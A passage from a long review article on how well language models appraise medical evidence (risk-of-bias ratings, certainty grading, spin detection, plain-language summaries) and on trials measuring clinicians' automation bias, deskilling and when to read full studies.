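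In *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which teams updating Cochrane reviews will compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The researchers can drop tools and add new ones during the study, as in trials of COVID-19 treatments. According to Gartlehner's presentation of the project, they will drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80% or the upper end of its confidence interval is below 95%. They will drop a data extraction tool if its rate of major errors, the kind that could lead to a wrong conclusion, exceeds 3%. The human researchers in otto-SR's own test had a screening sensitivity of 81.7%, barely above the 80% limit. Gartlehner also declares that his institution, RTI International, holds equity in Nested Knowledge. Cochrane expects results late in 2026, but only for screening and extraction.

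### Rating risk of bias

Judging a trial takes more interpretation than copying its numbers. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, gave ChatGPT-o3 50 randomized trials to rate with RoB 2, one from each of 50 published meta-analyses. Three people rated the same trials without seeing the published ratings and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers printed every rating, so a reader can count how often the model and the panel called a trial high risk overall:

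| | Panel: high risk | Panel: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: high risk | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Model: not high risk | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

The usual statistics follow from these four counts:

- Sensitivity: the model caught 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, or 45%.
- Specificity: it cleared 27 of the other 39, or 69%.
- Raw agreement: the two matched on 5 + 27 = 32 trials, or 64%.
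- Chance agreement: the model called 34% of trials high risk and the panel 22%. If the ratings had nothing to do with each other, both would say "high" for 0.34 × 0.22 = 7% of trials and "not high" for 0.66 × 0.78 = 51%, which comes to 59% before rounding.
- Cohen's kappa: (64 − 59)/(100 − 59) = 0.12. The model covered about an eighth of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The reviewers who rated these trials for the published meta-analyses also caught 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, so their sensitivity was the same as the model's. But they had far fewer false positives. They rated only one trial high risk that the panel did not, compared with 12 for the model. Their kappa with the panel was 0.51.

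Other tests of the overall RoB 2 rating have produced very different figures. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading journals. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (September 2026) included GPT-5. The weighted kappas in the table give partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, such as "low" and "some concerns".

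| Study | Model | Reference standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | Published ratings | Kappa 0.06 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Published ratings | Kappa 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | Published ratings | Weighted kappa 0.14 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | New panel of three | Weighted kappa 0.23 |
| *Retrieve-Then-Verify* | GPT-5 | Human ratings | Weighted kappa 0.78 |
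| Cao and colleagues | otto-SR | Published ratings after adjudication | AC2 0.98 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. Gwet's AC2, which Cao and colleagues used, is less sensitive than kappa to ratings that cluster in one category. In the earlier example of clustered ratings, where 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.17, AC2 would be 0.82. In Nyrhi and colleagues' study, Gemini's kappa of 0.13 corresponded to an AC2 of 0.45. An AC2 of 0.98 means almost complete agreement, but if nearly all the trials were at low risk, it would be weak evidence that otto-SR can pick out the few bad ones.

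The reference standard also matters. Gandhi and colleagues' panel started from scratch, while Cao and colleagues' adjudicators started from existing ratings. A person shown an existing rating may accept it because it is defensible, even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

GPT-5's result suggests that newer models are better at this, since o3-mini and GPT-3.5 reached only 0.42 to 0.44 in the same study. But GPT-3.5, a very old model, still did several times better there than o3 did in Nyrhi and colleagues' test, so the trials or the human ratings of them must have been easier to match. Agreement was much lower on how investigators measured the outcome (0.27 to 0.31) and on selective reporting (0.36 to 0.43).

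All four models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study failed to retrieve the public protocols that a rater needs to judge selective reporting, even when they correctly identified the registration number. Replacing the models' ratings in this domain with the human ones did not improve agreement on the overall judgment, because the models were also too strict in other domains.

The models were also inconsistent. When each model rated the same trials a second time, its kappa with its earlier ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52, so a clinician who asks twice may get different ratings.

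### What agreement with people can show

Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa between trained human raters at 0.15 to 0.20 for RoB 2, close to what Minozzi and colleagues found. A model at 0.13 is nearly as good as a person by that standard, but it may still not be useful. Gemini, which had the highest kappa of the four models, gave a high-risk rating to only 5% of the trials that human reviewers had rated high risk, so readers could not rely on it to warn them of bad trials.

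Human disagreement also limits how well any model can score. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the published reviewers and the new panel gave the same overall rating to 27 of the 50 trials. Any rating of the other 23 would disagree with at least one group, so no model's average agreement with the two groups could exceed 77%. ChatGPT's average was 41%, which means disagreement among people explains only part of its shortfall.

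High agreement with human reviewers is hard to interpret, because a model could achieve it by reproducing their habits, good and bad. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* had three experienced reviewers rate 46 trials from Cochrane reviews, and their judgments differed significantly from those of the Cochrane authors. A model's accuracy on those trials therefore depends on which group's judgments are treated as correct. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, the model's ratings sometimes differed from the Cochrane authors' on how much a lack of blinding or a certain amount of missing data mattered, which people also disagree about.

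Questions with factual answers would make a better test. Researchers could plant known flaws in trial reports and count how many a model finds, or ask it whether the registered primary outcome matches the published one. A clinician reading a single paper can also ask for facts instead of an overall rating. An answer such as "The investigators lost track of 60 patients on the tablet and 20 on placebo" can be checked quickly against the flow diagram, unlike a rating of "some concerns".

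Asking a second model adds less than it seems to. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify*, the models agreed closely on randomization and on deviations from treatment (0.83 and 0.86 on a multi-rater version of kappa), so they probably share mistakes. Pairing a model with a person looks more promising. *Can AI Critically Appraise Medical Research?* (Milne, 2024) discusses a 2024 study in which models alone appraised evidence worse than people did. The study found that working with a model might save the second human rater some effort when checking the reporting and methods of systematic reviews, but it did not help with harder judgments about how closely a trial resembled everyday practice.

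### Grading certainty

OpenEvidence's A-to-D grades come from EvidenceGrade, a feature the company added in July 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reports that software decides whether the question is suitable for grading, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. TechTarget reports that each paper receives its own letter, while Fierce Healthcare describes a final letter for the claim in the answer. Both can be true if OpenEvidence uses the papers' scores to set an overall grade.

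| Letter | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as small samples, surrogate outcomes or observational data on a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limits |
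| D | Case reports, laboratory or animal research, or reasoning from mechanism |
| U | Not gradable |

The letters resemble GRADE's four levels, but a GRADE rating applies to a single outcome. One letter for a whole answer can't show both high certainty about admissions and low certainty about kidney damage, which is the more pressing question for the 78-year-old man.

A rigorous systematic review can still provide very uncertain evidence. If reviewers search thoroughly but find only three small, badly run trials, the certainty rating will be very low even though the review itself is excellent. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told Fierce Healthcare that the model also weighs consistency, precision and directness, which should lower the grade it gives such a review. Whether it does so reliably needs testing. Strong recommendations need similar care, because guideline panels sometimes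 make them on weak evidence, for instance when patients would otherwise probably die.

EvidenceGrade also grades only the studies OpenEvidence retrieved, whereas GRADE raters work from a systematic search. If OpenEvidence misses a trial like COURAGE, the grade won't reflect it.

OpenEvidence calls the feature a "starting point" and a complement to formal appraisal. In July, its competitor iatroX suggested in *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* that GRADE-trained reviewers independently grade the same questions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet. Until then, a clinician can reasonably treat a C or D as a warning, but an A doesn't justify skipping the source check.

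Other systems are not much further along. The meta-pipe software includes a GRADE step, but its developers concede that they have only described a design that could work, whereas otto-SR's team has tested theirs. According to *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, the GRADE Working Group is building GRADErater, a module that will apply fixed decision rules. One rule might count how many thresholds for a worthwhile effect the confidence interval crosses. Fixed rules can be wrong, but a critic can see which rule lowered a rating, which is difficult with a language model.

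### Drafting conclusions

Spin easily swayed the models that Yun and colleagues tested. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, a study in *JMIR Cancer*, used this weakness to detect spin. The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials, each with two groups and one primary outcome, had met that outcome. Two people had already classified 146 of the trials as positive and 104 as negative. If a model classifies a trial as positive from the conclusion alone but as negative from the whole abstract, the conclusion may be misleading.

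The best model, o1, was right about 92% of the trials from the conclusion alone and 97% from the title and abstract. It misclassified ten negative trials in the way the researchers were looking for. Six of their conclusions left out the primary outcome, one emphasized a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms, because their conclusions clearly stated which treatment was better but the model did not identify that treatment as the control.

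Eight useful flags out of ten is a good rate, but the method probably misses a lot. Of ten randomly chosen negative trials that the model had classified correctly, one also had a conclusion that emphasized a subgroup. If that rate held for all roughly 90 such trials, the method missed about nine more questionable conclusions, although a sample of ten makes that estimate very uncertain. Only one author judged the wording, and nobody had labelled all 250 trials for spin.

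The method also depends on an honest abstract. In the invented heart failure trial, the abstract leads with the 40% reduction in younger patients and gives no P value for the trial as a whole. A model might well call that trial positive both times, so no mismatch would appear. A person can use a simpler check suggested by the researchers and ask whether the conclusion clearly states the result for the primary outcome.

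AI can also write the conclusions. Cochrane publishes a plain language summary with each review for readers without medical training. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports the HIET-1 trial, in which 465 adults were randomly assigned to read either three of these summaries or three on the same reviews that ChatGPT had helped to write and people had checked. Participants then answered ten comprehension questions.

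The average scores were 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 percentage points, well inside the 10-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Trust was about the same (3.98 and 3.91). Readers could not tell the two kinds apart, attributing 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55.4% of the human ones to AI. One epidemiologist in Colder Carras and colleagues' study was far better at telling them apart, so experts may recognize AI prose where the public does not.

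This trial is good evidence that AI-assisted summaries, once people have checked them, can be as easy to understand as Cochrane's own. It is much less conclusive for clinicians. The participants came from an online panel and had no patient to treat. They were tested on what a summary said, so a reader could score full marks even if the summary overstated the evidence. Clinicians have knowledge that might help them notice a mistake, but they also have less time and may act on one. The trial also covered only three reviews, too few to estimate how often ChatGPT makes errors.

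Devane and colleagues corrected the AI's numerical errors before anyone in the trial read the summaries, so the trial didn't test whether readers would have noticed them.

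## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

When a clinician consults an AI between appointments, nobody corrects its errors first. Several trials have tested how physicians respond to wrong AI advice, nearly all of them on diagnosis rather than on research evidence. Physicians sometimes follow wrong advice, even after training in how to evaluate AI output, but they also resist it fairly often. They usually do better with AI than without it when its advice is mostly right, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it is wrong.

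### Automation bias and its causes

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. It would be an error of commission to prescribe the heart failure tablet to the man of 78 because a summary recommends it, when his chart shows failing kidneys and the paper excludes such patients. Never asking about his kidneys because the summary doesn't mention them would be an error of omission.

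Researchers have proposed several causes, but the evidence for them is uneven. The most obvious is workload. Vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This would apply to an answer with 33 references, which is very hard to verify.

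Trust is another likely cause. A clinician who has checked 50 answers and found them all correct will probably not check the next one. This is a sensible way to save time, but the clinician may then miss a wrong answer. Inexperience may also contribute. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* suggests that people with little training, experience or confidence could gain the most from AI but are also the most likely to accept its mistakes. The same may be true of physicians who ask about fields other than their own.

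Fluent writing could make matters worse, because a wrong answer from a chatbot reads as well as a right one. Some trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of general practice in Germany, named this as a source of bias. Sánchez considers the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Finally, doctors may feel less responsible for checking an answer if they assume that the software company, the hospital that bought the tool or the journal behind the citation has already done so. Most of the German trainees insisted that they remained responsible. "So I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision," said one. But seeing an answer can be enough to influence a decision, and three of the trainees described cases where they had been at risk of this.

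Clinicians who ask a colleague instead of a chatbot can also be misled by bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### What imaging studies found

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. Some of the clearest figures come from mammography. Sánchez reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience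 reduced the effect but did not remove it. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings.

A small study of ten British breast-screening readers measured errors of omission. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts, evidently because the absence of a prompt reassured them.

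Nonetheless, AI did well in MASAI, a Swedish trial in which investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Some radiologists in the trial probably deferred to bad suggestions too, but the benefit from good suggestions outweighed the harm. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in imaging because a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it.

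Clinicians also sometimes reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after a correct suggestion in only 8%.

### A trial with planted errors

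The most direct test of a chatbot is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

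The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unaltered. The other 22 saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The score for the physician's top diagnosis was also lower in the group with planted errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger than the difference between the group averages.

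Subtracting the two averages gives a gap of 11.6 percentage points, but the study's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that estimates the gap for physicians of similar ability working on the same case. Such a model can account for each physician contributing several scores, some cases being harder than others, and some physicians not finishing in time. For example, if the physicians with planted errors had happened to finish more of the easy cases, their raw average would be misleadingly high, and the adjusted gap would be wider than the raw one.

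Both figures understate the harm from one wrong answer, because the advice was correct in three of the planted-error group's six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where it would be twice as large, at about 23 points before adjustment or 28 after. Under that assumption, the physicians averaged about 62% on the cases with planted errors. That is a serious drop, but it also means they often rejected the bad advice or never looked at it.

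Both groups had AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with correct advice. It can't show whether the physicians with planted errors did worse than they would have without AI. It also doesn't show that training is useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. The researchers gave 72 trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests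 and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green signal. Each rating averaged the scores from three models of different families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the abstract gives only the average over all six cases, not separate figures for wrong and correct advice. An average gain of 7.6 could mean that the nudge added 15.2 points on the three cases with errors and nothing on the others. It could equally mean that the nudge added 20 points on the cases with errors but lowered scores by 4.8 on the rest, because physicians had begun to doubt good advice. The abstract also doesn't mention extra time, and the trial can't show which part of the nudge worked because physicians saw both parts together.

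The signal is only as reliable as the three models that produce it. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer, but they are less likely to detect one they would make themselves. Tests of risk-of-bias ratings suggest that models do share mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could leave the physician more confident in the wrong answer than if there were no light.

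A general warning is simpler. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Explaining the AI's decisions is less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that it doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. References in an AI answer might have a similar effect on readers who never open them.

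### Trials with a group that had no AI

To find out whether AI helps, researchers need to compare physicians who have it with physicians who don't. The table gives the main results of four such trials. None of the AI's errors in these trials were planted.

| Trial | Physicians | Score without AI | Score with AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 2 (−4 to 8) |
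| *GPT-4 assistance*, 2025 | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| LUMS, trained physicians | 58 | 43% | 71% | 28 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 43 | 75% | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 27 | 75% (from the AI-second group) | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, although GPT-4 alone outperformed them with a median score of 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

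*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, from the same research program, had better results. It covered decisions about treatment and testing, which are closer to the decisions for which clinicians consult research. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Graders gave credit for good answers but did not deduct points for bad ones, which favors anyone who writes more. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points. In a separate rating, 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without could have caused severe harm, so GPT-4 did not obviously increase the danger.

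The trial at LUMS, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found by far the largest benefit. Both groups had taken the 20-hour course, but only one then had access to GPT-4o. The control group's low score left more room for improvement than in Goh and colleagues' trial, so training is only one possible reason for the difference.

Sánchez describes Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and concludes that AI doesn't help with such reasoning. This is too pessimistic, given the results from LUMS and from Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026).

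Everett and colleagues reused Goh and colleagues' vignettes and scoring, but changed how physicians worked with the model. A customized GPT-4 analyzed each case and listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. The second group first answered with conventional resources, and the 75% in the table comes from these initial answers. This group therefore had two attempts at each case, and a second attempt without AI might also have raised their scores.

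The order made little difference to the total score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, it scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). One reason may be that the physician's opinion influenced the AI too. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received the physician's opinion with the case, but only 3% of the time when it went first. A clinician who wants an independent view from a chatbot should probably ask without mentioning a preferred answer.

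This trial doesn't show that the AI should go first in general, because the AI averaged 87% working alone, so its influence usually helped. Physicians who had committed to their own answer might resist wrong advice better, but a trial without planted errors is a poor test of that. Even in this trial, seeing the AI's opinion lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, while it raised the score in 52.

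### The break-even error rate

These results can be combined in a simple formula. Let b be the number of points that correct advice adds compared with no AI, and h the number that wrong advice costs compared with no AI. If a share e of the answers are wrong, the average effect of having AI is:

(1 − e) × b − e × h

This is positive when b > e × (b + h), so AI helps as long as the error rate is below b/(b + h).

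If correct advice adds 5 points and wrong advice subtracts 15, the break-even error rate is 5/(5 + 15), or 25%. With errors in 10% of answers, the average gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 points. With errors in 40%, physicians lose 3 points on average and would do better without the AI.

The planted-error trial supplies b and h only as a sum, since the distance from wrong advice to correct advice is b + h. On the assumptions above, that is about 28 points. The trials in the table supply something close to b, but slightly too low, because the AI's natural errors had already reduced the benefit. If N is the benefit measured in such a trial and e₀ is the AI's error rate there, then N = b − e₀ × (b + h). Rearranging gives:

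b/(b + h) = e₀ + N/(b + h)

The AI's error rate could rise by N/(b + h) above its level in the trial before the benefit disappeared. With Goh and colleagues' 2 points, this margin is 2/28, or 7 percentage points. With Everett and colleagues' results, it is 24 points when the AI goes second and 35 when it goes first. The 28 points from LUMS would give a margin of 100, so even an AI that was always wrong would do no harm. That is hard to believe, and it shows the danger of combining trials with different cases, physicians and scoring. The lower figures are rough too, but they suggest that a tool with a small average benefit could lose it without making many more errors than it already does.

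A single trial that measured both numbers on the same cases would give a better estimate. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* has a suitable design. In January 2021, Japanese researchers gave 22 physicians 16 vignettes, and half of the physicians also received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each vignette. The list included the right diagnosis for eight vignettes and omitted it for the other eight. Comparing the two groups on each set of eight would give b and h separately, though both estimates would be imprecise with only 11 physicians per group.

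Liu and colleagues cite a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below its level without AI. They also report that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This figure presumably refers to odds, since probability could increase tenfold only if at most 10% of decisions were accurate to begin with. The British mammography study gives h directly for errors of omission, as a loss of 32 points in sensitivity.

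A nudge raises the break-even rate only if it reduces h proportionally more than b. If a warning makes clinicians half as likely to follow any advice, good or bad, b falls from 5 to 2.5 and h from 15 to 7.5, and the break-even rate is still 25%. Such general skepticism reduces the harm from a bad tool but also loses half the benefit of a good one. If clinicians instead learn to doubt only the wrong answers, so that h falls to 5 and b stays the same, the break-even rate rises to 50%.

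The main weakness of the formula is that points on a vignette don't measure harm to patients. A clinician might lose the same number of points for a tenfold overdose as for a forgotten blood test. If one kind of error could kill, h should reflect that, and the acceptable error rate may then be far below 25%.

### Loss of skill

The formula compares a clinician with AI to the same clinician without it, but regular use might make the unaided clinician worse, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible polyps. They compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

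The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) means they missed such growths in about one more patient in 17. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Critics have focused on the study's design. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and Sánchez notes that a seasonal effect, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the result. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined earlier. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. The study is a reason to run a better one, but it hardly proves that AI makes doctors worse.

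Even if the loss is real, AI could still be worth using. In one randomized trial, similar software raised the detection rate by 14.4 points, from 40.4% to 54.8%. An endoscopist who gained that much with the software and lost 6 points without it would still have a higher overall detection rate unless more than about 70% of procedures were done without AI. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different hospitals, but it shows why deskilling matters most where the software is often unavailable.

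For critical appraisal, the more worrying possibility may be never-skilling, Liu and colleagues' term for trainees relying on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. A doctor who has never read a flow diagram won't know to ask about missing patients. There is no good evidence yet on whether never-skilling happens. Low agreement between trained raters shows that appraisal skills were already modest before chatbots arrived, so some doctors have little skill to lose.

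### From diagnoses to evidence summaries

No published trial appears to have planted errors in AI summaries of research and measured what clinicians then decided. The SPIIN trial came closest, since its spun abstracts slightly misled clinicians, but people wrote those abstracts. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* did plant errors in AI text, altering critical medical details at three places in GPT-4o's versions of hospital discharge instructions and showing them to participants beside the originals. But it studied the public's trust in health information, and clinicians reading a summary rarely have the original open beside it.

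That difference is the main reason to be careful about applying the diagnostic trials to summaries. In a vignette, the symptoms and test results that contradict a wrong diagnosis are on the page. If a summary leaves out the kidney exclusion, the clinician has to open another document to find it. Errors in summaries may therefore be harder to catch than the Lahore trial suggests. Experience with summaries of patients' records is consistent with this. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is harder to detect than invented information.

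Many errors in summaries would do less damage than a wrong diagnosis, which usually leads to the wrong treatment. A summary that says "reduces" instead of "reduced" may not change anything. If, in the formula, an overgeneralized claim loses only 2 points and an accurate summary adds 5, the break-even error rate is 5/7, or 71%, and even the high rates that Peters and Chin-Yee found for most models would be tolerable. But the loss depends on the patient, and could easily be 15 points or more if the summary omits the detail that rules the patient out.

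These trials also have an unusually high proportion of errors. Physicians who see three bad recommendations in six cases may become suspicious and be more careful than they are at work. In practice, they might see dozens of good answers before a bad one and have stopped checking by then.

An experiment by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, is closer to the problem of judging a treatment. They told physicians that an AI had classified each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

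The 105 physicians in the analysis gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favorable label and 56% of the others. After 60 outcomes that contradicted the false label, they still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. This may be partly because they treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the favorable label, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug didn't work at all.

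At the start, these physicians had no reason to distrust the labels, so it was reasonable to follow them. Their mistake was to learn so little from the results. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI and beliefs about its reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug, which is some evidence that trust was not the main cause. No group received labels from a human expert, and people might have been just as slow to reject those.

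Most of these studies used written cases and imaginary patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where some specialists were given a chatbot's assessment. The researchers could not distinguish those specialists' notes from the notes of doctors without it, and took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting what the AI wrote. This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the AI usually agreed with the doctors, and a few harmful errors would be very hard to see in such a comparison.

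Some clinicians may respond to errors by no longer using the tool. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, comments from physicians suggested that even minor perceived inaccuracies led some of them to disregard the summaries entirely. This protected them from the remaining errors, but they also lost the accurate information in the summaries.

A trial of evidence summaries would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give clinicians a patient and a treatment decision, then randomly assign each clinician to their usual sources, an accurate AI summary, or the same summary without the sentence that excludes such patients. Comparing each summary with the usual sources would give b and h for the decision itself. If the full paper were linked, they could also record who opened it.

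## Deciding when to read the study itself

Until someone runs such a trial, clinicians have to judge when a summary is enough. Nobody has time to read every study, but a clinician who accepts every summary will sometimes choose the wrong treatment. A sensible decision depends mainly on how likely the summary is to be wrong about the patient and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The case for reading in full

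Early definitions of evidence-based medicine made the treating clinician responsible for appraising evidence. The *Sicily statement on evidence-based practice* quotes one that describes "an ability to assess the validity and importance of evidence" before applying it to everyday problems. In *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue that people should still do this appraisal in the age of chatbots. They would let models search, screen and extract data, but they count a model's output as information that becomes evidence only once people have judged the methods and decided whether the result applies. Their paper is an essay that supports this view with arguments rather than experimental data.

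Some flaws, such as the 80 missing patients in the invented heart failure trial, may show up only in the full paper, but a model with the full text can usually report such facts if asked. The risk of hidden flaws is a good reason to look at the eligibility criteria, flow diagram and results tables, but a weaker reason to read all ten pages.

A human reader also provides a second check. If a model gets 5% of summaries wrong and a reader misses a fifth of those errors, only 1% of summaries will contain an error that nobody catches. The reader will miss more if the summary has already shaped what they expect to find. The check is needed even when the sources are excellent because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a model's summary isn't automatically as authoritative as its source.

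Clinicians must also consider their responsibility to the patient. Wu and colleagues argue that an accountable clinician uses validated evidence where it exists and is open about relying on values where evidence is limited. But doctors are responsible for many things they never check themselves. A doctor who adjusts insulin after a blood test does not repeat the test. The laboratory runs control samples and knows its error rate, whereas a clinician rarely knows the error rate for an AI answer. Clinicians are therefore responsible for finding out whether anyone competent has checked the answer, and for checking it themselves if nobody has and the decision matters.

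The last argument is that people lose skills they don't use. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, warn that learners may acquire shallower knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. Zorcic and colleagues, who publish the AI-written newsletter on new trials, believe the risk to critical thinking is "overstated". Neither group measured whether doctors become worse at appraising studies. Wu and colleagues add that people can't supervise an automated review if they can't tell sound appraisal from text that merely resembles it. Some clinicians must therefore keep the skill, but they could do so by reading one trial a week in full or joining a journal club, without opening the paper behind every decision.

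### The case against it as a general rule

The usual objection to reading the studies is that there are too many. In 1979, investigators published about 14 trials a day. *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* (Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers, 2010) takes its title from the daily totals by the time it was published. Zorcic and colleagues cite later estimates of about 140 trials and 80 reviews a day, and *Epistemonikos*, a paper on a database of reviews, puts the number of reviews at 104. Minozzi and colleagues' raters took an average of 28 minutes to assess one outcome. At that rate, assessing one outcome from each of a day's 140 trials would take about 65 hours.

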